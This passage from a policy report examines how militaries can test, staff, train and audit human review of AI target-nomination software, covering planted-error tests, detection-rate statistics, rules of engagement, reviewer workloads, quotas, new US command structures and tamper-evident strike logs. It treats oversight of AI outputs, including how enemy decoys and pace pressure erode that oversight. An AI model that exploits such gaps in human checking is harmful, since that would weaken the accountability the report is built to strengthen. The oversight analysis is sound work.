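Testers start by choosing scenarios. Some should come from the missions the headquarters expects, and others from conditions at the edge of the software's use limits, such as dust, a broken video feed or a barrage that triples the number of nominations. The AutoPractices Project also calls for unforeseen edge cases. Under the Pentagon's manual, the independent test data must share no items with the data used to train and tune the model, and testers must not give the test data to the developers.

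Next, the testers plant nominations that they, but not the reviewers, know are wrong. The software's past mistakes are the best source, because invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. The errors should be of different kinds, such as a wrong label, an out-of-date image, or two reports based on the same intercepted call.

The proportion of wrong nominations in the test should also match the proportion in operations. If about one in ten is wrong in operations, the test should use the same rate. People tend to miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare, as weapons in airport luggage are, so a test in which half the nominations are wrong will make reviewers look better than they would be at work. Testers should run the test in an exercise, because an error planted in a live queue could lead to a strike.

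The participants should resemble the people who will do the job. A supplier's engineers know the software too well, and a commander asked to lend four reviewers may choose her best. The gap between West Point cadets and the public in the aircraft-recognition experiment suggests how much the choice of participants can change the result.

After measuring how the team performs, testers need a baseline without AI. Half the reviewers can work through one set of recorded footage with the software and a second set without it, while the other half use the software only on the second set. This keeps testers from mistaking a difference between people, or between an easy set and a hard one, for an effect of the software.

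Suppose that with the software the cell finds 40 real targets and passes two wrong ones, while without it the cell finds eight real targets and passes one wrong one. The software has reduced the share of wrong targets from one in nine to one in 21, but doubled their number. Someone has to decide whether that is an improvement, and the test at least makes that choice explicit.

Repeating the baseline can also show whether people are losing skills. If the reviewers' unaided score falls every year, they are becoming less able to take over when the software fails. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate committee's draft defence bill would have the Pentagon assess how AI use affects "the maintenance and retention of essential warfighter skills".

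The last step is to repeat the test when something important changes, such as the software, the place or the people.

### What to measure

Seven measures cover most of what the headquarters needs to know. Each can mislead if testers use it alone.

| Measure | What testers record | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection of wrong advice | The share of wrong nominations that reviewers reject | Reviewers who reject almost everything score well |
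| Rejection of right advice | The share of correct nominations that reviewers reject | Reviewers who approve almost everything score well |
| Decision time | Minutes of actual checking for each nomination, including the shortest | An average hides the nominations that got thirty seconds |
| Workload | Reviewers' ratings of effort and time pressure, or their errors on a small second task | People get used to overload and stop reporting it |
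| Situation awareness | Answers to factual questions when testers freeze the exercise and blank the screens | Reviewers may know many facts but not the one that matters |
| Calibrated trust | Whether reviewers rely on the software less where it is less accurate | Trust can be right on average and wrong in every condition |
| Successful override | The share of necessary interventions that people attempt and that take effect in time | Counting only the attempts leaves out the occasions when nobody tried |

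Calibrated trust is the easiest of these to measure badly. Suppose the software is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 70% of the time in dust. Reviewers whose trust is calibrated check more and reject more in dust. Reviewers who always check to the same moderate degree may trust the software too little in clear weather and too much in dust, yet their average trust on a questionnaire would look about right. Testers can instead ask reviewers how likely they think each label is to be correct. If a reviewer is well calibrated, about 80% of the labels they rate as 80% likely to be correct should be correct.

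An override succeeds only if it has the effect the person wanted. The order that led to the F-18 shootdown took effect at once, but not in the way the tactical director intended. In the review cell, testers could check whether rejected nominations stay rejected.

Pentagon testers should also be careful with the word "workload". In the Department of Defense's manual, it means how much work the system can handle, not how hard reviewers find their own work. Elsewhere, though, the manual calls for quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of operators.

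### How many planted errors are enough

The headquarters requires its reviewers to detect at least 90% of wrong nominations. Catching nine out of ten in an exercise is weak evidence that they meet this requirement, because reviewers with a true detection rate of 75% would do at least that well about a quarter of the time.

Suppose the headquarters wants to be 95% confident that the true detection rate is above 90%. If the rate were exactly 90%, the chance of catching 29 planted errors in a row would be 0.9^29, or about 4.7%, and it would be smaller at any lower rate. A perfect score on 29 independent errors is therefore just enough to support the claim. If the headquarters allows one miss, the test needs 46 errors, and if it allows two, the test needs 61.

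The shorter test takes less work but fails many good cells. A cell that detects 98% of errors has a 56% chance of passing the 29-error test and an 88% chance of passing the 61-error test. The headquarters has to choose between them beforehand, because extending the test after a miss makes it easier for a weak cell to pass. If the headquarters starts with 29 errors and extends the test to 61 only after a miss, a cell that detects exactly 90% of errors has about an 8% chance of passing overall, instead of 5%.

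If one nomination in ten is wrong, a test with 29 planted errors needs 290 nominations, which would take four reviewers about 12 hours at ten minutes per nomination. The longer test would take about 25 hours. This is a serious commitment for a busy headquarters, though small compared with the resources a campaign requires.

These figures assume that each planted error is a separate trial. That assumption fails if:

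- the same grain store appears 29 times with small changes;
- one reviewer notices a planted error and warns the others;
- one person judges most of the errors;
- all the errors come in one quiet hour.

The loss of information can be large. Suppose four reviewers judge 15 errors each, and the headquarters wants to draw a conclusion about reviewers in general. If results from the same person have a correlation of only 0.1, a standard correction divides the 60 errors by 1 + 14 × 0.1, or 2.4. This leaves the equivalent of about 25 independent errors, fewer than the shorter test needs. It is better to have more reviewers judge fewer errors each, on different days.

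### Why approval rates reveal so little

A commander may ask why she needs a test when the software already logs how often her reviewers approve its nominations. Suppose 10 of every 100 nominations are wrong, and reviewers reject 5% of the correct ones.

| Out of 100 nominations | Reviewers detect 50% of errors | Reviewers detect 90% of errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct nominations approved | 85.5 | 85.5 |
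| Wrong nominations approved | 5 | 1 |
| Total approved | 90.5 | 86.5 |
| Share of approved nominations that are wrong | 5.5% | 1.2% |

The weaker cell approves only four more nominations in a hundred than the better cell, but five times as many wrong ones. The commander could not safely infer anything from the difference of four, because other things can cause it. If the software improved so that only six nominations in a hundred were wrong, the better cell would approve 89.9, almost as many as the weaker cell does now. A cell that caught half the errors but wrongly rejected 9.4% of the correct nominations would approve 86.5, the same number as the better cell does now.

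A very high approval rate can still be a warning. If 10 of 100 nominations are wrong and reviewers approve 99, they have approved at least nine wrong ones. But we can only conclude this if we know how many nominations are wrong, which the log does not record.

### Retesting

An update can improve the software but make the team's results worse. Suppose a new version makes five mistakes per hundred nominations, down from ten, but the remaining mistakes are subtle. Reviewers now rarely see an error, so they become less careful and catch half of the mistakes instead of 90%. The number of wrong nominations that get through rises from 1 to 2.5 per hundred, even though every test of the software alone shows an improvement.

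Fully testing the reviewers after each weekly update would leave them little time for anything else. It is more practical to run every new version of the system through a fixed library of cases, which needs no reviewers. If the new version makes new kinds of mistakes or its confidence scores shift, reviewers judge a sample of the affected cases. The team takes the full test at set intervals and after any major change.

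US rules already support part of this arrangement. After a weapon's initial operational tests, the U.S. Department of Defense's directive requires further testing of any changes to make sure they have not degraded critical safety features, using automated tools "whenever feasible". The manual requires programme managers to set criteria in advance for new tests once a system is in service. It also requires testers to support monitoring and a return to an earlier version if problems appear.

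Boardman and McNeish also consider review particularly important when an armed force uses a system in a new environment or context. A cell that passed in open farmland may fail in a city, even with the same software. A large turnover of staff is also a reason to retest, since many of the people tested earlier have left.

### What the official rules demand

Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons "against adaptive adversaries", meaning enemies who change their methods in response. The requirement applies however the armed forces buy the weapon, and whether or not the Pentagon's central test office oversees it. An urgent-need waiver does not remove the requirement.

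The directive counts human error and faulty human-machine interaction among the causes of "failure", so a test that left out the operators would miss some of the failures it is meant to reduce. The directive also says that minimising failure does not mean never engaging a target, which is a good reason to record the correct nominations that operators reject as well as the errors they miss.

Before a weapon is fielded, the senior reviewers must verify that its capabilities, interfaces and training "have been demonstrated to allow" people to exercise appropriate levels of judgement. This comes close to requiring a team test. Weapons exempt from senior review, such as a supervised ship's gun, do not need this verification, but the armed forces must still test the gun and certify that its operators have been trained to exercise judgement.

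The manual is more explicit about people. Testers must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it performs outside its expected range, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. The manual also covers AI-enabled software tools acquired through the defence acquisition system, so it can apply to a target list that the directive leaves out. However, it sets no pass mark for users, and it excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature, so it does not yet cover language-model agents that assemble battlefield information.

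Two Department of Defense guidebooks on developmental testing, which takes place while a system is still being built, offer advice on such tests. *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) calls for tests of calibrated trust and human-machine teaming. The *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), published seven months later, describes the department's measures for such teaming as "not yet comprehensive or mature". Testers therefore have instructions to evaluate the team but must work out much of the measurement themselves.

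NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, might help with this. It gave the Pentagon (through the National Security Agency) and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). None appear to be public, but the memorandum requires publication only "where appropriate". Its description of the methods mentions checking conformity and sustaining high-security AI systems, but not human judgement. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, thought the memorandum emphasised the right things about testing, but warned in Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen".

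JSP 936 sets the general standard in Britain. Boardman and McNeish describe how testing could work there, in a government-sponsored research paper that does not set policy. They expect acceptance tests to include trials with users in live or simulated settings. They also want assessors to cover the full range of intended uses, including combinations of systems.

### The test office after the 2025 cuts

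Someone independent has to judge whether the tests are good enough. In the United States, much of that work falls to the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an office Congress created in 1983. The armed forces' agencies carry out most operational tests, while DOT&E sets standards, approves test plans for the larger programmes and reports on the results.

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shed functions he considered redundant or not required by law, and estimated that this would save $300 million a year. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, and was cut to 30. The order also allowed for 15 military staff and ended contractor support, according to the Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office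 May Be the Deadliest Move Yet*.

The office has since regained some posts. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, lists them by department in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). They add up to 89 before the order, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Other accounts give 126 before the order.

The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programmes had been cancelled or merged, so the fall does not mean that 92 active weapons lost oversight. But staff told GAO's auditors that they had more programmes to cover, or programmes outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented" shortfalls. Gaps in expertise opened in electronic warfare, among other fields, which is worrying because an enemy can jam a weapon's radio link or imitate its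 target. GAO also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

According to a letter from members of Congress, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), GAO found that in February 2026 the Pentagon's operational testing office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 "middle tier" efforts, a fast track for prototypes and quick fielding. GAO was also concerned that the armed forces might be using that route to avoid operational testing. The letter says the testing office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July, which makes it harder for outsiders to see which weapons had problems.

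Congress, by contrast, used the defence act for fiscal year 2026 to require the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job. The Senate committee's draft for 2027 would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous and AI-enabled systems work as expected against adaptive enemies. However, the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. If both the draft and the cut were adopted, the office would have fewer people to carry out a larger duty.

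The Pentagon's test policies also need improving. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations on them, such as involving testers in acquisition strategies, testing repeatedly during development and getting continuous input from users. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to the letter from Congress, it had not acted on any of them by August 2026.

### Rare events, clever enemies and moral judgement

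Testers learn little about very rare failures, even from a well-run test. To show with 95% confidence that something goes wrong less than once in 10,000 decisions, they need about 30,000 decisions without a failure. At ten minutes each, that is 5,000 hours of reviewing. Testers can run the software alone 30,000 times overnight in a simulator, but they cannot do that with a tired crew. Assaad and Dorsey add that data covering every aspect of a battlefield is almost impossible to assemble, since the terrain, the population and the presence of civilians keep changing. Limits on the system's use therefore have to provide much of the protection against rare disasters such as shooting down an airliner.

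An enemy who studies the reviewers can choose which mistakes they face. Suppose a cell detects 95% of ordinary errors but only 30% of heated decoys, and one planted error in 13 is a decoy. Its overall detection rate is exactly 90%, so it meets the requirement. Once the enemy learns which decoys work, he will use more of them, and the rate will fall towards 30%. Testers can reduce this risk by reporting each kind of error separately and by having their own team try to fool the cell. That team will find some weaknesses before the enemy does, but he has more time to look for others and more reason to keep trying.

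Moral judgement is harder to test because testers can know whether a building is an ammunition store, but have no agreed answer to whether the danger to the school next door is excessive. They can still test whether the school affects commanders' decisions by showing one group the target with the school empty and a similar group the same target with the school full. If both groups approve the attack equally often, the children are probably not influencing the decision, which would mean that the tracking condition for meaningful human control has failed.

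If the second group approves fewer attacks, the commanders have at least responded to a relevant reason, but the test cannot show that they gave it the right weight. A panel of officers and lawyers could score the commanders' explanations, though agreement among the panel might only reflect the habits of the force they all serve in. The commanders also know that nobody will die in an exercise, and some will decide differently in real operations.

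## Organising command, staffing and training

A review cell that passes its tests in May can fail in July with the same software. Two experienced reviewers may have gone home, the commander may want more targets before an offensive, and the only officer with authority to slow the software may be asleep. At UN talks in Geneva in June, Bode (2026) used the term "nominal human control" for cases in which people appear to perform important legal, safety and ethical functions but lack the time, information or cognitive capacity to do so. Good design can supply the information, but time and cognitive capacity depend more on how the headquarters assigns authority, fills its shifts and treats people who object.

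Command, staffing and training affect legality as well as efficiency. *Risks to IHL Compliance* (Kwik, 2026) lists the operators' condition, military procedure and institutional culture among the factors relevant to lawful use, alongside training data and the presence of civilians.

### Who may start, widen, approve and stop

On every shift, somebody must have the authority to activate the system, widen its limits, approve a target and stop an attack. More people should be able to stop the system than to do any of the other three, provided that stopping it by mistake does little harm. A junior reviewer who mistakenly halts the nomination software loses the headquarters a few minutes' work, but people may die if she mistakenly widens the search area. Switching off the ship's gun by mistake could do more harm, so the captain should name the officer on each watch who may do it.

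Only someone at least one level above the people under pressure to widen a limit should have the power to widen it. A commander can delegate approval of strikes more freely, by type of target. She might let a subordinate approve strikes on launchers in open country but decide on any target near a village herself. Referring a decision upward takes time, and the superior may be out of contact, as the Iranian Tor-M1 operator's superiors reportedly were. The order therefore has to state what happens if nobody answers. Outside self-defence, the safer default is not to attack.

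AI can also move decisions up the chain of command, because a general who sees every drone feed may start directing every strike. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* warns of micromanagement at the expense of "mission command", in which a commander sets the aim and lets subordinates work out how to achieve it. It treats centralised and delegated command as two ends of a spectrum, and the right balance depends on the mission. For the review cell, that probably means setting the limits centrally and leaving the checks to the people who can see the evidence.

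Giving a commander authority does not set a standard for how well she must use it. The Cove finds no such standard in published Australian doctrine for decisions where AI has written the recommendation and the whole cycle takes less than 90 seconds.

### Writing limits into rules of engagement

Rules of engagement already set out when a military may use force and who may authorise it, so they are well suited to setting limits on AI. In the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Tobias Vestner of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy describes what they could contain. They can restrict a system to a geographical zone or a list of tasks, set time checks, and specify whether human control is direct, shared or supervisory. They can also state when an operator must report something unexpected to a superior and when a commander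 must take legal advice. They usually define who may change each limit, so a force can adapt its rules during an operation while keeping control over changes.

The traditional format of rules of engagement may not be detailed enough for AI. Armed forces often draw on catalogues of numbered rules, each giving or withholding a general permission. The Asser Institute's *Controlling Military Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports on a workshop led by Jonathan Kwik and colleagues, where legal, military and technical experts worked through a fictional case. They agreed that rules of engagement remain fundamental, but that AI may also need flexible directives written for a particular context. Boddens Hosang, of the Dutch defence ministry's legal department, writing in a personal capacity, thinks the traditional concept can accommodate AI, though the rules may eventually have to be written for specific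 weapons instead of operators.

The two positions are compatible. A numbered rule can authorise the use of nomination software, and a directive beneath it can set the conditions. For the hypothetical review cell, such a directive might read:

1. The review cell may use version 4.2 of the nomination software in Area North until 0600 on Friday, to nominate rocket launchers, ammunition stores and command posts. It may not use the software to nominate homes or named people.
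2. The cell accepts at most 18 nominations an hour. A reviewer checks each one for at least ten minutes, using at least one source other than the software, before the cell passes it to the commander.
3. The head of the cell refers any nomination within 500 metres of a known school or hospital to the legal adviser and the civilian-harm officer.
4. Any member of the cell may stop the software. Only the head of the cell may restart it, after recording why it stopped.
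5. Only the joint force commander may widen the area, add a type of target, raise the hourly limit or shorten the check. She takes legal advice first and records her reasons. The change lapses after 24 hours unless she renews it.

Each sentence of the directive tells somebody what they may or must do, and an inspector could check whether they did it. The automatic expiry matters because emergency permissions tend to stay in force after the emergency ends. The directive is also short enough to condense onto the kind of memory card that soldiers often carry. But a reviewer cannot use the reference to "version 4.2" unless their screen shows the version number. Military lawyers usually write these rules, so they would need an engineer to work with them.

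### The staffing arithmetic

The earlier figure of 24 ten-minute reviews an hour was based on four reviewers working without stopping. If breaks, handovers and questions from the commander take up 15 minutes of each reviewer's hour, each has 45 minutes left for reviews. Together they have 180 minutes, enough for 18 reviews, so the directive sets the limit at 18 an hour.

The software still produces 60 nominations an hour, so 180 minutes of review time allows three minutes for each. Spending ten minutes on each would take 600 minutes. At 45 minutes per reviewer, the cell would need 14 reviewers (600 ÷ 45 = 13.3). The headquarters can therefore cap the number of nominations, hire ten more people or lower its ten-minute standard.

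The table compares these choices using invented rates, and a real headquarters would have to measure its own. In this example, one nomination in ten is wrong and reviewers reject 5% of correct ones. They catch 90% of wrong nominations when they have ten minutes for each review, but only 50% when they have three.

| Choice | Correct targets passed per hour | Wrong targets passed per hour | Main cost |
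| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four reviewers, flow capped at 18 | 15.4 | 0.2 | 42 nominations an hour go unexamined |
| 14 reviewers, ten minutes each | 51.3 | 0.6 | Ten more trained people on every shift |
| Four reviewers, three minutes each | 51.3 | 3.0 | Five times as many wrong targets as with 14 reviewers |

The cap would leave 42 nominations unexamined. About 38 of them would be correct, and some would be launchers that go on firing at soldiers or towns. This military loss is smaller if the software often nominates the same object twice, or if most targets are ammunition stores that will still be there tomorrow. Putting launchers first in the queue would help, provided that a named officer is responsible for that rule.

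Hiring reviewers costs more than the number of seats suggests, because keeping one seat filled day and night takes four people on 42-hour weeks. Going from four seats to 14 therefore raises the number of trained reviewers needed from 16 to 56. Fourteen reviewers on shift can handle 63 nominations an hour, only three more than usually arrive. If 90 arrive in one hour, 27 are left over, and the cell takes nine hours to catch up. With 16 reviewers on shift, it would take an hour and a half.

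During a barrage on a city, a commander might reasonably lower the standard by accepting shorter checks on launchers in empty country. Of the 180 reviewer-minutes available each hour, the reviewers could spend 100 on ten nominations in built-up areas and the other 80 on 26 three-minute checks in empty country. That would allow 36 reviews an hour, twice the cap. This arrangement depends on sorting the two groups correctly and on tests showing that three minutes is enough in empty country, but it is probably the best one until more reviewers arrive. The commander should make this choice openly and set an end date, because otherwise tired reviewers will lower the standard themselves by working faster.

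### Do slower forces lose?

Some argue against waiting for reviewers because a faster enemy will win. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues that American staffs, organised on a 200-year-old Napoleonic model, are too slow, and that their centralised structure makes them vulnerable to Chinese cyber, electronic and long-range attack. It recommends smaller staffs supported by AI, which it describes as cutting decision times from days to minutes. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", as quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

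*Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, from the Canadian peace research organisation Project Ploughshares, quotes a stronger version from Alex Wang, then head of the military AI supplier Scale AI, who predicted that AI agents would carry a war to "decisive victory" before the weaker side grasped that it had begun. Project Ploughshares replies that such warfare is a choice that law and policy can shape, and that designers should build for oversight and intervention as well as speed. This is a good answer to the claim that machine-speed war is inevitable, but it doesn't show that a state that chose restraint would be safe from one that did not.

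A review cell can be slow because it handles few target nominations an hour or because each one takes a long time. Adding reviewers solves the first problem without shortening any check. As for the second, if it takes an hour from spotting an ammunition store to hitting it, cutting the review from ten minutes to three saves about 12% of that hour, and moving the aircraft closer might save more. If software has reduced the rest of the process from days to minutes, the headquarters has time for a ten-minute review.

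The speed argument is much stronger when the target is a launcher that drives away eight minutes after firing. A ten-minute review would end too late, so the commander has to decide beforehand in what area, and under what limits, her forces may strike a launcher they have just seen fire. CSIS's point about vulnerability is also a reason not to put 56 reviewers in one building. They could work from several sites far from the front, but they would then depend on communications the enemy will try to cut.

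### Practising doubt

On these figures, a reviewer who completes four or five checks an hour meets a wrong nomination about once every two hours. If she passes it, she may never learn that it was wrong. When she practises with planted errors, she promptly learns what she missed, as she seldom does on the real job. Trainers can begin with many errors so that she learns what they look like, then reduce them to the real rate so that she also practises staying alert. They should keep the practice cases separate from those in the formal tests, because otherwise the tests will measure how well she remembers the cases.

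Reviewers also need practice with the software switched off. The AutoPractices Project recommends continuous training in checking and criticising a system's outputs, partly so that people keep their own skills. It also recommends training on edge cases, on jamming and hacking, and on what to do after a failure, with updates whenever the system changes. Four hours of training in a 42-hour week would raise the number of people needed for 14 seats from 56 to 62. A headquarters that leaves these extra people out of its staffing plan will probably cancel the training in the first busy week.

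Because general warnings about the software are not enough, reviewers need to connect their doubts to something they can see, such as dust over the target, an image three weeks old, or two reports that rest on the same intercepted call. In one simple drill, the reviewer writes down what would show that the label is wrong, then looks for it before passing the nomination. Some practice cases should look suspicious but be correct.

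*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes how hard this can be for well-trained people. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. The incident shows that agreement among sources can be misleading, especially when everyone already expects to see the enemy. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped, but he opposes letting machines make such decisions in close combat. His story alone does not establish the second point, since a human made the mistaken decision.

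Boredom is the opposite problem, and *Meaningful human command* suggests varying the tempo of systems in simulation before operations to keep people alert and engaged. Trainers for a review cell could follow two quiet hours with a sudden rush that includes one serious error.

Commanders need training too, and the AutoPractices Project considers training on how people interact with AI particularly vital for senior decision-makers. In an exercise, a commander could predict what each order will make the system do before giving it. The officer whose order led to the F-18 shootdown might have learned this way that the order "ready" could make the system fire.

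### Protecting people who refuse or delay

Soldiers already have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, but a reviewer's doubts are rarely that clear, so she most needs permission to delay. For example, she may think it somewhat more likely than not that a building holds grain, while the software shows 87% confidence that it is a target and her commander is waiting.

The AutoPractices Project's interventions include "tactical patience", a deliberate reduction in tempo. Bode adds that users need ways to challenge a system's outputs and to pass concerns along the chain of command. She thinks their effect depends on an organisational culture open to feedback.

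A commander cannot create such a culture by order, but she can set rules that make it more likely:

- a reviewer's hold stands until a second reviewer has looked at the evidence independently;
- anyone who overrules both of them signs for the decision;
- superiors may not mark a reviewer down for the number of holds she places;
- reviewers can take a concern to someone outside their own reporting line.

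Under these rules, an over-cautious reviewer could hold up attacks on launchers that are killing people. A time limit on the second look would reduce the delay, and her results on planted cases would show whether she often holds up correct nominations. The protection should cover honest mistakes in both directions. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. People are more likely to do that if an honest report does not end their careers.

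### Lawyers, civilian-harm staff and quotas

Additional Protocol I requires its parties to make legal advisers available to commanders. An adviser explains what the law permits, and the commander decides. At 51 passed targets an hour, an adviser with 45 working minutes would have less than a minute for each, so having her review them all would be another form of nominal control. It makes more sense to have her help draft the limits first and then to send her the hard cases, as the third rule of the example directive does.

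She should also keep the software's scores from replacing legal reasoning. A score of 87% does not show who lives next door or whether the attack is worth the harm. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) warns that protection for civilians will gradually weaken if states substitute probabilistic outputs for legal assessment.

Civilian-harm staff supply much of that missing information. They track schools, clinics and displaced families, estimate who is likely to be near a target at a given hour, and compare those estimates with the results of strikes. If they learn that a school has reopened, they need to be able to pause target nominations near it immediately. They should not report to the officer responsible for the number of targets, because doing their job well will often reduce that number.

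Quotas can quickly undo all of this. With the flow capped at 18, the cell passes about 15.6 targets an hour on the figures above, of which 0.2 are wrong. Suppose the commander asks for 17, an increase of only 9%. The software's nominations are no better than before, so the reviewers can reach 17 only by passing some they would have rejected, and two-thirds of those are wrong. If they pick among them at random, the number of wrong targets rises from 0.2 to 1.1 an hour, about six times as many. It would rise less if they passed the least doubtful ones first, but they would still be passing nominations they doubted.

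A commander can ask for a military result, such as fewer rockets landing on the port, without specifying how many targets the cell must approve. If reports must include the number of approvals, they should also include the reviewers' latest detection rate.

### What the new US structure allocates

Defense Secretary Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. It is to be a combatant command, a top-level military headquarters led by a four-star general or admiral. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* that it is meant to address an acquisition system that has not kept pace with technology.

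In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports obtaining a memo of 30 November that gives the command's approved mission as integrating the forces and industry to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and deliver "persistent combat power". The command is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, and the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. Project Agincourt, the team setting up the command, had until 4 December to direct the services on career fields for robotics. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will create its own component of the command.

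This could improve human control if it gives operators a proper career, common training and enough time to learn their systems. Scattered drone programmes struggle to provide these. But most of the stated mission concerns supply, and the mission does not settle who may use the weapons.

Most of the responsibilities already set out in writing belong to another official. On 29 June, the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, put one manager in charge of most unmanned and autonomous programmes, excluding large existing acquisition programmes (*Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, 2026).

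| Responsibility | Who holds it, on the public record | What is still unclear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buying and fielding unmanned systems | The portfolio manager | How the manager will share this work with the new command |
| Safety standards, readiness for mass production, halting fielding | The portfolio manager | What test result would make the manager halt a system |
| Policy on autonomy | The Under Secretary for Policy, coordinating with the manager | What the revised Directive 3000.09 will require |
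| Using the systems in operations | Outside the manager's authority; existing commanders | Whether the new command will direct attacks or only equip others |
| Careers and training | The services, under Project Agincourt's direction | Whether training will cover unaided work, refusal and delay |

Having one manager with the power to halt fielding at least makes it clear whom to ask. But the same manager has to deliver systems quickly, oversee their operational tests and decide when they are ready, under a memo which states that "speed of execution is paramount". The manager must report test outcomes to the Deputy Secretary every quarter, which is some check, but may also contribute to the performance evaluations of staff on loan from other offices. A tester on loan who recommends a delay could therefore be evaluated partly by the manager whose schedule it would disrupt.

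Other incentives also favour speed. The Department of War's (2026) January AI strategy requires its leading projects to show progress to the Deputy Secretary every month, and gave each combatant command 30 days to name at least three projects to follow their lead. According to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), the new command will measure success by how fast an operational problem gets a fielded, scalable solution. The project's leaders added that "urgency does not excuse imprecision", but the announcement gives a measure only for speed. These targets apply to fielding equipment, not to strikes, but they could still reduce the time crews have for training.

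Software like the review cell's has no obvious place in this structure. The portfolio manager's list covers swarming software and AI for unmanned systems, and the new command's mission is about unmanned capabilities. Breaking Defense reports that Agent Network, a separate project under the AI strategy, is developing AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". No public document makes anyone responsible for deciding how many people must check the agents' recommendations.

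Congress must authorise a new combatant command by statute, so it could ask for answers before it agrees. Bot Mutiny's *Hegseth's Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), summarising reporting by The Intercept, notes that the Pentagon had released few details beyond brief descriptions and memos. Under the November memo, the Defense Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if no legislation arrives. Some decisions about who may activate, widen or stop these systems could then be made in internal orders that the public never sees.

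## Records, audits and responsibility

If internal orders determine who may expand a system's use or stop it, outsiders can find out how officers used those powers only if there is a record. Inspectors need it to check whether staff followed orders, courts to decide whether anyone broke the law, and legislatures to see whether their rules have changed anything.

Suppose the review cell passes a grain store as an ammunition store, and the strike kills nine farm workers. The log of this invented strike might contain these entries:

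| Time | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| 18:05, the evening before | The joint force commander raises the limit from 18 nominations an hour to 60 and orders the cell to clear its queue every hour. The ten-minute check stays in force. Legal advice: none recorded. |
| 02:14:20 | A reviewer opens nomination 388. The screen shows "Ammunition store, 87%". Software version 4.2. |
| 02:15:02 | She opens the drone image that the software used, which is 26 hours old. |
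| 02:17:10 | She passes the nomination. Reason given: "lorries at gate". Nominations waiting: 41. |
| 02:31:00 | The strike commander approves the attack. His screen shows "passed" but not the age of the image. |

The reviewer broke the rules by spending 2 minutes 50 seconds on a ten-minute check and opening no source of her own. But the order set a pace of 60 nominations an hour, which left the four reviewers only three minutes for each. If the log had begun when she opened the nomination, an inspector would have seen only her part in the mistake.

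### What to record, and what a log cannot prove

A useful log records orders and settings as well as the reviewer's clicks. It shows who set the confidence threshold and the hourly limit, why, and on whose advice. For each decision, it records the recommendation as displayed on screen, the evidence the reviewer opened and how old it was, the time she spent, any change of mind, her reason, the software version and the queue length. It also includes rejected nominations, because an inspector who sees only the disasters cannot tell whether the cell handled them differently from its other cases.

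Two current proposals cover part of this, but neither mentions the queue or the person who lengthened it. The Cove suggests an after-action record for every strike based on AI advice, naming the model, its confidence score, the checks people made and any doubts about the training data. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), a bill Senator Mark Kelly introduced on 4 June 2026, would require records good enough for a review after the attack, covering target data, "decision logic" and operators' actions.

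An inspector cannot replay the decision from a version number alone, because the drone feed has changed since. The headquarters has to keep a copy of the data the software used. If a language-model agent assembled the evidence, the headquarters must also keep the agent's output, since the same input may produce a different answer next time.

Even a complete log cannot prove that a reviewer thought about a decision. It can show that an image stayed open for two minutes, but not that she looked at it. A logged reason such as "Lorries at gate" may be her real reason or a phrase she pastes into every entry. An inspector can look for patterns, such as the same three words in 300 entries, ask her to explain a few decisions from the evidence she had at the time, and check her score on planted errors. These checks cannot establish her state of mind at 02:17, but courts routinely infer states of mind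 from evidence no better than this.

Somebody may also alter a log after a bad strike. Giving each entry a digital fingerprint, calculated from its own text and the previous entry's fingerprint, can help protect against this, because changing one entry would change every later fingerprint. The headquarters could still rewrite the whole chain, so it should regularly send the latest fingerprint to an office outside its command. If the log still matches that fingerprint later, this shows that nobody has changed the entries it covers since it was sent, but not that they were true when staff made them.

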